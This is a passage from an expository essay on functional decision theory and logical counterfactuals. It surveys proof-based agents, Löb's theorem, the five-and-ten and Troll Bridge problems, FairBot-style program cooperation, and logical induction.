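An agent could have run a different algorithm, even though the algorithm she runs can't return a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider a variant of FDT that they call FDT′. An agent following FDT′ goes through a list of decision functions, works out how well she would do if she ran each one instead of her own, and takes the action that the best one outputs. Her own function, *d*, carries out this search and isn't on the list.

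In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examined *d* to make its forecast. If the agent holds that forecast fixed while she imagines running different functions, a function that two-boxes always looks $1,000 better than one that one-boxes, so she two-boxes, as CDT recommends. If she lets the forecast vary with the function she imagines running, she must again make the impossible supposition described earlier, that *d* behaves like some other function.

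She could also suppose that her code had been different from the start. Jessica Taylor defended this approach in 2020 in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. Taylor imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y. Code A cannot produce a policy of taking Y after those observations. So if the robot had such a policy, it would have had some other code, perhaps B, and would have seen B when it looked. This supposition doesn't require an impossible world, but it does require a different past, since the programmers must have written B and something must have led them to write it.

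A commenter on the post objected that these worlds may be too unlike ours to guide a decision. Suppose a robot has often chosen between going left, which always pays $10, and going right, which pays less. To evaluate going right, it imagines versions of itself with a built-in exception that occasionally makes them go right. Worlds that produce such odd programs may also have odd rewards. If one in ten of them pays far more than the real world can, then once the robot has gone left about 90% of the time, a version that received the high reward will make going right look attractive. The robot goes right for a while, then the cycle repeats, so it never settles on going left even though all its experience favours doing so. The commenter admits that this is only a rough sketch of the robot's reasoning.

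Taylor replied that if a program goes right when left is obviously better, we would naturally conclude that it has a different goal or isn't maximising anything. A logical counterfactual instead has the stranger requirement that going right is the best way to achieve the program's original goal. Taylor's reply seems correct, but it doesn't show that the robot should care about the lucky versions.

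Taylor also expects her approach to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat what sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. This could make it fail the third test. If a lesion influenced which code people run, an agent who supposed she had different code might also have to suppose she had no lesion, and would then refuse to smoke.

### Correlations that survive a change of code

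Another proposal from the online discussion defines dependence in terms of changes to an agent's code. A prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations she couldn't disrupt by choosing which source code to run. A prediction made by reading whatever code she chooses meets this condition, but one based on nationality doesn't, because a Scot predicted to one-box could choose code that two-boxes without changing the prediction.

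A published critique tests the definition on a predictor that doesn't model the agent. The predictor has watched her play 100 earlier rounds, and forecasts one-boxing if she one-boxed in more than half of them. The definition's proposer thinks an agent who can change her strategy and wants to outwit this predictor should not treat its forecast as dependent on her action. But the critic points out that the decision procedure she uses now also produced her earlier choices, which caused the forecast. If the procedure always returns "one-box", she now gets $1,000,000, and if it always returns "two-box", she gets $1,000.

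She can do slightly better if she knows she will only ever face this kind of predictor. If she one-boxes in just over half of the rounds and two-boxes in the rest, the box stays full, and her average winnings approach $1,000,500. The critic also objects that the definition mentions only predictors, even though two calculators can depend on the same sum without either predicting the other.

The definition also doesn't specify when the agent chooses her code. Suppose a predictor copied her program yesterday and ran it. If she rewrites the program today, her choice may no longer match the forecast, so even a perfect simulation would count as a mere correlate. If she has to choose her code before the predictor copies it, the definition becomes a version of the precommitment test and, like that test, misses an independent twin. We could stipulate that changing her code changes every copy of it,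 but then we need to know what counts as a copy, which is the second test.

### One algorithm with different inputs

Even exact copies of an algorithm may receive different information. In round 60 of the repeated game, the agent remembers 59 earlier rounds, so her algorithm has a different input than in round 1. An account of logical dependence must determine which of the algorithm's outputs vary together.

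*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, by the forum user loops (2026), describes a thousand agents who follow the same deterministic procedure and cannot communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who didn't volunteer receives $1,000,000, while volunteers receive nothing. If all the agents observe exactly the same things, they will all choose alike. Each loses $1 if they all volunteer and nothing if none do, so they shouldn't volunteer.

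Now suppose that each agent sees a different serial number from 1 to 1,000. The procedure could return "volunteer" for one number and "don't" for the other 999. An agent who hasn't yet seen her number would expect to gain just under $999,000 from this policy. An account that makes all thousand outputs vary together can't represent this policy. An account that makes the outputs independent can represent it, but gives no agent a reason to volunteer, because volunteering only costs her $1. On loops's tentative reading, the version of FDT that chooses single acts treats the outputs as independent, so nobody volunteers. The version that chooses policies ranks a thousand of them as equally good, each with a different volunteer, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify how to break the tie.

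Choosing a policy works here because every agent runs the same procedure. If half of them ran a slightly older version, each agent would need to know how much the other half's policy varies with hers. This requires a measure of similarity between algorithms, which FDT still lacks.

### Which algorithm does a machine run?

Comparing two algorithms is possible only if there is a way to tell which algorithm each machine runs. This is hard even for short programs. Suppose the agent's program A returns 1, meaning one-boxing, and another program B returns 5 without using A. An exact search for A inside B finds nothing, which is the right answer. But an exact search would also miss a disguised copy of A, so we might allow the searcher to rewrite B first, provided that the new version provably returns the same value. She could then rewrite B as

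5 + x × (A − 1).

This returns 5 for any number x, because A − 1 is zero. If she replaces A with 2, meaning two-boxing, the rewritten program returns 5 + x. She can get any answer she likes by choosing x, so B seems to depend on A in every possible way. An exact search therefore finds too few copies, and a search that allows any provably equivalent rewriting finds far too many.

Physical systems add another difficulty because they don't come divided into subprograms. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and a suitable pattern of cells can act as a computer. The rules refer only to cells, so an account of dependence would need a method for identifying the agent's algorithm in the pattern.

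MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If a minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the devices determines which description is right. Similarly, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would depend on how we interpret its output, and so would whether FDT recommends one-boxing or two-boxing.

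A defender of FDT can reply that the mechanism that fills the box determines how to interpret the model's output. Suppose the agent's program returns +1 for one-boxing and −1 for two-boxing, and the predictor's model always displays the opposite sign. If the mechanism fills the box when the model displays −1, the box is full when she one-boxes, so she should one-box. If it fills the box on +1, the box is full when she two-boxes, so she should two-box and collect $1,001,000. In each case, her best choice doesn't depend on which algorithm we say the model runs.

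This deals with simple changes of notation, but not with contrived interpretations. A long enough codebook could match the motions of molecules in a wall to the steps of almost any program. A defender could exclude such cases by requiring a simple codebook, so that the physical system rather than the codebook does the computing. But simplicity is a matter of degree, so borderline cases would remain, and they could matter because even a very weak dependence can change the choice. The reply also assumes that the model's display would have been different if the agent's algorithm had returned something else. It can show that the algorithm doesn't need a unique name, but it still needs an account of that counterfactual.

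### Do these counterfactuals exist?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty with counterpossibles as "technical rather than philosophical". They see evidence that reasonable heuristics exist in how mathematicians reason about unproven conjectures, and in people's ability to notice that someone is predicting them and think through what this implies for their choices. They are less confident elsewhere in the paper, where they call discovering logical dependence from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and say they don't know whether Pearl's framework can solve it.

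Taylor returned to the subject in October 2026. Posting as jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, she argues that the problem is philosophical as well as difficult. She also defends a stronger claim:

1. FDT requires counterfactuals about what would follow if a program behaved differently from how it does.
2. No such counterfactuals exist, because the question of what would follow isn't well posed.
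3. FDT is therefore ill-defined, and no adequate formalisation of it is possible.

Her target is the equation in the 2017 paper, not timeless or updateless decision theory or an evidential version of logical decision theory.

To make the first step precise, she starts with a consistent mathematical theory, T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Whenever a Turing machine (an idealised computer) halts on some input, T must be able to prove that it halts and what value it returns. In a *computational logical counterfactual*, the supposition is a false claim about whether a machine halts or what it returns, or another claim that provably implies such a falsehood.

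The definition shows why ordinary deduction can't evaluate FDT's suppositions. If the agent's algorithm returns 1, T proves that it does. T also proves that a machine can't return two values on one input, so adding "it returns 2" to T produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

Some false suppositions about a machine are consistent with T. Consider a machine that searches for a contradiction in T and halts if it finds one. Since T is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove this. The false statement "the machine halts" is therefore consistent with T. This exception doesn't help an agent deciding what to do, because once her algorithm returns a choice, a complete record of its computation is enough to prove what it returned.

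This defeats accounts that let the agent draw every conclusion that follows from T, but it doesn't by itself exclude accounts on which she stops earlier or hasn't yet worked out what her algorithm returns. Taylor's 2020 post considers a view of the second kind, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but while she is deciding, she doesn't know what she will do and can ask what each option would imply. But her conclusions are relative to what she has worked out so far. An observer with more computing power already knows her choice, so for that observer every conditional about the other options is trivially true. The agent and the observer may then disagree about whether she chose well, with no neutral way to settle it. Taylor had held this view herself, and this relativism was a main reason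 she came to prefer policy-dependent source code.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also deny that FDT needs facts about impossible situations. They compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. On this view, hypotheticals are tools for evaluating options, which need not describe any possible world and can be useful even if they omit most of reality.

The forum post *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates this with a story about a robot that launches pizzas across the asteroid belt. The robot promises to use the shortest route, but a pizza takes an hour to arrive. The customer sues, using a simulation of the launch to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot is deterministic, so it could not have chosen that route, and it objects that an accurate simulation of the whole station would never show it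 doing so. The court accepts the customer's simulation anyway. When robots try to plan with the whole-station simulation, each simulated robot starts another simulation, until the program runs out of memory.

The story is a good defence of ordinary planning, including the kind CDT recommends. The customer can vary the launch and ignore the robot's program because the pizza's flight doesn't depend on any other copy of that program. An agent in Newcomb's problem can't ignore her own program, because the predictor has a model of it and she needs to know what the forecast would be. She must leave out enough of the program to treat its output as undecided, but keep enough to connect that output to the forecast. The customer wonders whether a comprehensive simulation could ever be useful for planning, but the story doesn't provide a method.

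Calling the problem technical would be reasonable if we knew how to recognise a solution. A customer who doubts the pizza simulation can test it by launching another pizza and timing it, but no experiment can make the same program return a different output on the same input. Researchers could instead build agents that construct their hypotheticals in different ways and judge them by how much they earn, which wouldn't require facts about impossible worlds. But they would first have to agree on which problems are fair tests, and on whether an agent deserves credit for money it receives because of how it was going to choose. Supporters and critics of FDT already disagree about both, which favours Taylor's weaker claim that the problem is partly philosophical. Her stronger claim, that the counterfactuals don't exist, could be true even if one of these agents did very well.

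## Building the account from proofs

If an agent is a computer program, ordinary proof might settle what would follow from its choice. Given its own source code and the code of the world around it, the agent can look for a proof of "if I do *a*, I get *u*" for each option, then take the option with the best provable payoff. This doesn't require drawing a graph or describing an impossible world. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a version of this agent that is only a few lines long.

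### An agent that searches for proofs

Let A() be the program that makes the agent's choice, and U() a program that describes the world and returns the agent's payoff. The agent reasons in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what a program returns. The agent works through the possible payoffs from best to worst:

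```
def A():
    for each payoff u, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                return a
    return the first action on the list
```

The arrow means "if … then" in the logician's sense. "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. It is therefore true whenever X is false, which causes most of the problems described below.

Here is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code:

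```
def U():
    if A() = "one-box":  box = 1,000,000     (the predictor's run)
    else:                box = 0
    if A() = "one-box":  return box          (the agent's own choice)
    else:                return box + 1,000
```

The agent first tries to prove that some action pays $1,001,000. According to the code, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it finds no proof. It then tries $1,000,000. Substituting "one-box" for A() on both lines gives that payoff, so the proof exists and the agent one-boxes.

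This leaves one gap. If PA could prove that the agent doesn't one-box, it could also prove "A() = one-box → U() = 1,001,000", because the "if" part would be provably false. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that the order of the search prevents this. The agent would find the conditional at the start and one-box, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument covers two-boxing. So if PA proves only truths, the agent finds no proof at $1,001,000 and reaches the genuine proof.

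The same agent refuses to pay in retro blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein in which CDT does badly even if its followers can rewrite themselves. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original code. He will plant a virus that would cost the agent $150 million, but only if he is confident that the agent will pay $100 million to disable it. A follower of CDT sees no point in reprogramming itself to refuse, because this has no effect on the copy. The proof-based agent first looks for a proof that some action loses nothing. It can prove that if its program returns "refuse", the researcher's copy does too and no virus arrives, so it refuses.

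### The five-and-ten problem

A small change to the search can make such an agent fail at a much easier task. It can take $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* gives it this program:

```
def A():
    search for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds one with x > y:  return 5
    else:                                return 10

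def U():
    return A()
```

The agent takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. That looks sensible, since taking the $5 never pays more. But with a long enough search, the agent always takes the $5. The culprit is this statement, P:

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

Now suppose that PA proves P.

1. The search finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, A returns 5.
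2. U returns whatever A returns, so U returns 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
3. A doesn't return 10. The second half of P has a false "if" part, so it is also true.
4. Both halves are true, so P is true.

So if P is provable, it is true. The agent would believe that taking the $10 pays nothing, and this would be only vacuously true, because the belief led the agent to take the $5.

The four steps suppose that a proof of P exists but don't show that one does. It seems equally possible that the search finds nothing and the agent takes the $10. A theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955 rules this out.

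### Löb's theorem

Suppose PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, PA can then prove P itself. Writing □X for "PA proves X", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it proves anyway. This is surprising because one might expect PA to prove it for every statement. If PA could prove it for 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

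*AI cooperation in practice*, by the forum user Cousin it, describes a program that illustrates Löb's theorem. The program searches for a proof that it returns 1, and if it finds such a proof, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then 3, and it returns 0 if all three searches fail. PA can verify from the code that if there is a short enough proof that the program returns 1, the program finds it and returns 1. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the program returns 1.

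To prove the theorem, logicians construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then P".
2. PA can check its own proof of S, so it also proves that S is provable.
3. From these two, PA proves P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
4. By assumption, PA proves that P is true if it is provable. So PA proves "if S is provable, then P".
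5. But that is what S amounts to, so PA has now proved S. It can check that proof too, and so it proves P.

The argument needs only a few properties of provability and self-referential sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also have these properties, so the difficulty isn't limited to arithmetic. Those logics become inconsistent when applied to agents who can reason about themselves, and the paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

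In the five-and-ten problem, the four steps above use only the two programs, so PA can carry them out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, the search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5. More thinking would not help the agent, because the argument contains no mistake.

An agent can make the same mistake even if it isn't written to favour the $5. *Embedded Agency* also considers an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about both actions, whichever action the proof favours. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the code of U is so simple. But replacing U with a more complicated program that provably does the same thing makes the genuine proof longer and hardly changes the bad one, so the agent takes the $5.

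Making the agent uncertain about which problem it faces does not help much either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same argument can still apply in the case where it does.

People have no difficulty taking the $10, even when they know in advance that they will. Someone who asks what would have to be true for her to take the $5 might answer that she would have to be blind, but this absurd supposition doesn't lead her to take the smaller sum. Kocurek argues that the problem of counterpossibles arises only on a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for people but may hold for artificial agents. A program that reasons from its complete source code is an obvious candidate.

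### A rule against knowing one's own choice

The usual repair is the "chicken rule". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem follows this rule, and PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The code of U also gives a short proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10". Since the payoff can't be both 0 and 10, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, there is no such proof. The agent therefore can't find a proof that gives the wrong payoff for taking the $10, so it takes the $10.

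The chicken rule keeps the agent from proving what it will do, but only if the agent checks for such proofs thoroughly enough. Suppose the agent checks with PA but then accepts conditionals from a stronger theory, which includes the axiom that PA is consistent. The stronger theory can prove that the chicken rule is never triggered, so the argument from Löb's theorem works again inside that theory, and the agent takes the $5.

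The same thing can happen with a single theory if the agent checks only short proofs and later accepts very long ones. A long enough proof can show, by enumerating every short proof, that none of them triggers the rule. So the check has to be at least as strong as the search that follows it, both in its axioms and in the length of the proofs it covers.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, describes a problem that the chicken rule doesn't solve, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means crossing when the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for not crossing.

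Almost every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. But the agent that searches from the best payoff down refuses to cross. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that PA proves Q. Suppose also that the agent crosses.

1. Staying away provably pays 0, so the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0, or if a chicken rule has made it cross after a proof that it wouldn't.
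2. A proof that crossing pays 10 or 0, combined with the proof of Q, shows that the agent doesn't cross. So PA has proved in either case that it doesn't cross.
3. But it does cross, and a record of its computation proves that. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if Q is provable, Q is true. PA can verify this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Q. The agent concludes that crossing would mean disaster, and does not cross.

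One commenter found this reasoning sane. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski accepts that this makes staying away reasonable for such an agent. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The mistake is harder to excuse in a version with probabilities. This agent takes the action with the higher expected utility, except that it immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that exception. Suppose the agent is certain that crossing has utility −10. It would then cross only because of the exception, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would in fact have utility −10. By Löb's theorem again, the agent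 becomes certain that crossing has utility −10.

The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the loss from the explosion is only 0.000001 and crossing safely is still worth 10. If the agent thought the bridge had even a 1% chance of being safe, crossing would be worth about 0.1 and it should cross. It doesn't cross because it assigns zero probability to the bridge being safe.

Experience doesn't reliably correct the error either. Demski reports that a learner using logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved statements, may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. A simple reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it starts out confident enough.

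Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". Like a follower of EDT who gives up smoking, the agent avoids an act because taking it would be a sign that something is wrong inside the agent. Demski thinks this gets the order of reasoning wrong. A chess player considering a strange move should work out where it leads before deciding that only a bad player would make it. If she rejects the move because it looks mad, and it looks mad only because she rejects it, she has learned nothing about the move.

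An agent might try to avoid such conditionals by comparing proof lengths, trusting "if I cross, I get −10" only if it is much easier to prove than "I don't cross". Troll Bridge began as a reply to this idea. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, an action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the alternative yields 5. The bad conditional passes this proof-length test, but it still isn't a believable account of what would happen.

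The proof-based approach has trouble with or without the chicken rule. An agent without the rule may take the $5, while an agent with it can infer from an unexpected action that its own logic has failed. The second difficulty arises in a problem where someone punishes agents for inconsistency in arithmetic. Such a person is hard to imagine, and Demski allows that the problem may simply be too hard.

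### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs that read each other's source code and then play a single prisoner's dilemma. As in Fourny's example, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

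Earlier authors had found a program that cooperates with itself and never with a defector. This program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots form a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. But as Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a single comment to one copy makes them defect. Running the other program to see what it does avoids this fragility, but two programs that do this may simulate each other forever.

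Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, no program can exploit FairBot. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which isn't obvious because each cooperates only if PA proves that the other will. Let F be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and G be "the second cooperates with the first".

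1. The second program cooperates if PA proves F, so □F → G.
2. The first cooperates if PA proves G, so □G → F.
3. If PA proves "F and G", it proves each part. By the previous two lines, both parts are then true. So □(F and G) → (F and G).
4. PA can verify all this from the source code. By Löb's theorem, it proves "F and G".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two FairBots need not have the same code, programming language, or even axioms. But the result depends on what they do when they find no proof. A program with the opposite rule defects if it proves that the other will defect and otherwise cooperates. The same four lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two such programs defect against each other. Both pairs are symmetrical, and each program responds to what it can prove about the other, so mutual prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation.

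FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates no matter what, though defecting would earn more. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It needs a stronger theory for this second proof, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot, for example, defects against a defector because PA contains no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists.

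The table shows what each program on the left earns against each program along the top.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but this doesn't make it the best possible program. Barasz and colleagues prove that for any two programs of this general kind that ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. One of their examples cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. Yudkowsky and Soares had the same difficulty when they tried to define a fair problem.

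These programs don't need unlimited computing power. Critch's paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and two FairBots that search only up to some large limit still cooperate. This is unexpected because reasoning about the other program's proofs about one's own proofs, and so on, would seem to exceed any limit. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the theory of these limited programs in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, their theorem states that dependence as a condition. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives five ways to get a similar result without Löb's theorem. The simplest requires knowing that one program cooperates only for reasons the other can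 verify.

The result shows that two programs can depend on each other's choices without sharing code or simulating each other, but it doesn't explain what would happen if one of them chose differently. FairBot follows a fixed rule and doesn't calculate what it would earn by defecting. The programmer compared the payoffs when writing the rule. Barasz and colleagues say that their theorems don't show that rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

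### Searching for both answers at once

FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, December 2026) proposed a program with no default action. It searches the proofs of PA one by one for a reason to cooperate or a reason to defect, and acts on whichever it finds first. If it finds neither, it runs forever.

The motivation for the new program is what happens if PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that the other program will cooperate, so FairBot would certainly cooperate. The new program might cooperate or defect, depending on the order of its search. This could matter for Troll Bridge, whose argument relies on what an agent with inconsistent logic would do, but the post doesn't apply the design to that problem.

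The author used a computer to search for conditions that work. The program cooperates once it proves that there is a proof that the other program cooperates. It defects once it proves that, in the list of all proofs, a proof of the other program's defection comes before any proof of its own defection. With these conditions it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, defects against an unconditional defector and cooperates with itself. The last result again uses Löb's theorem, and an intermediate step that the AI model Claude found after the author's software ran out of time.

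So the new program matches FairBot against these opponents, and like FairBot it fails to exploit the unconditional cooperator. Because it has no default, it sometimes gives no answer. The author also admits to having no rationale for the two conditions except that they work, which makes it hard to tell whether the design would extend to other games.

### Results on the six tests

Proof search handles one of the hardest requirements well, which is finding every place where something computes the agent's algorithm. The agent doesn't need a method for recognising translated or hidden copies of its code, because any proof that connects its output to the payoff accounts for them. The approach also handles the program whose only instruction is to return "one-box". PA proves that the program returns "one-box" without referring to the agent, so this output stays the same when the agent supposes that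 it two-boxes.

| The account must… | Result for proof search |
|---|---|
| give informative answers about impossible outputs | Passes for the agent's own options, if it can't prove what it will do; fails for an observer who can |
| find every computation of the algorithm | Passes wherever PA can prove the connection |
| separate predictors from correlates | Passes for a program with a constant output; fails in Troll Bridge |
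| allow partial dependence | Fails, except for known chances |
| stay stable when the agent reasons about itself | Passes the five-and-ten problem with the chicken rule; fails in Troll Bridge |
| suit an agent with limited computing power | Finite versions exist, but the searches are far too long to run |

Proof search is easily made to fail when an observer uses it to evaluate another program's actions. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", which pays 1, when "Med" would have paid 2 and "High" 3. Suppose an observer searches for the program's best action and considers "Med" before "High". PA proves that the program doesn't return "Med", so it also proves that if the program returned "Med", it would get 3. The search therefore recommends "Med". Benson-Tilsen's argument doesn't help, because the program ignores the recommendation and so never makes the proved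 statement false. The method therefore can't be used to determine what another agent should have done, or what a simple agent could have done. Soares and Fallenstein also ask whether something as simple as a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

The agent can handle known probabilities, such as a predictor's error rate, if the programmer makes U return an expected payoff. The agent needs a proof that an action leads to a definite payoff, and an expected payoff is a definite number even when the predictor is unreliable. For example, if a predictor runs the agent's code and then misreports the result 1% of the time, PA can prove that one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

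Approximate copies are harder for this account to handle. If the predictor runs last year's version of the agent, and PA proves that this version one-boxes, the agent counts the opaque box as full whatever it does and takes both boxes. It gives no weight to how similar the two versions are, because a proof either connects their outputs or doesn't.

A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev shows how this can hurt a powerful agent. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to write 1. The agent simulates the human, proves that the number is 9, and writes 1. The human chose 9 because of a rough idea of how the agent would respond, but the agent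 treats the 9 as fixed because it can calculate the number without knowing its own choice.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that logical implication may be the wrong way to understand "what would happen if". Their example is the claim that if P equalled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. Whether P = NP is an open question in computer science, roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The claim seems informative, and it would still seem so after somebody proved that P and NP differ. But such a proof in PA would also make it provable that if P equalled NP, the encryption would not fail. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure there is a satisfactory way to decide which laws of logic should give way in such a supposition. They suggest that a theory of uncertainty about logical facts might help, but an agent that replaces proofs with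 conditional probabilities would face EDT's problem with options of probability zero.

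## Building the account from probabilities, graphs and impossible worlds

An agent who relies on proofs gives no weight to a connection she suspects but can't prove, such as the resemblance between her program and last year's version of it. Probabilities could express such a connection, but they would have to be probabilities of mathematical statements, and standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about those. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every other truth of arithmetic, anyone certain of that sum would also have to be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π, even if she had never calculated it.

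*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a reasoner can assign probabilities to statements she has neither proved nor refuted, and improve those probabilities by thinking for longer.

### A market in mathematical statements

They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Every statement has a share, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.
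2. Each day, a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, look at the prices so far and place orders. The time each may take can grow with the number of days, but only as fast as some fixed power of that number.
4. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

A trader can profit without knowing what a statement means. If the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 80 cents, buying both guarantees a profit of 20 cents. A market that kept offering such prices would lose money without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop offering them. Similarly, if no trader can efficiently guess distant digits of π, the market eventually gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

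*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, states the main theorem, which is that a computable logical inductor exists for every process that supplies theorems.

An agent who uses such a market to make decisions needs probabilities for statements about her own output, which depends on those probabilities. This circularity could easily produce a paradox, as with a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so there is always a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

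### Conditioning on one's own output

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs last year's version of the agent's program. In earlier problems, the two versions have agreed 99% of the time, whichever choice the current one made. She hasn't finished deliberating, and the market gives these probabilities:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Her algorithm returns "one-box" | 0.594 | 0.006 |
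| Her algorithm returns "two-box" | 0.004 | 0.396 |

The probability of a full box is 0.594 / 0.6 = 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.004 / 0.4 = 0.01 conditional on two-boxing. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent only needs a market whose prices have come to reflect how often the versions agree. It doesn't need a graph or a proof that they agree.

This is EDT applied by an agent who is uncertain about her own reasoning. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that EDT's conditional expectations are the correct counterfactuals, because a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from them. With the figures above, for example, she expects $11,000 conditional on two-boxing. But if she holds the contents of the box fixed, it is full with probability 0.594 + 0.004 = 0.598, so she expects that two-boxing would bring her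 $599,000. If she used both figures to price bets on her winnings that are void unless she two-boxes, the bookmaker could buy from her at the low price and sell to her at the high one.

A causal decision theorist can avoid the trap by pricing all such bets at $11,000 and using the other figure only to compare acts. Stalnaker's two-boxer, who bets against having won the million, does this. So the argument shows which expectations should set the price of a bet, but not that the same ones should guide choice.

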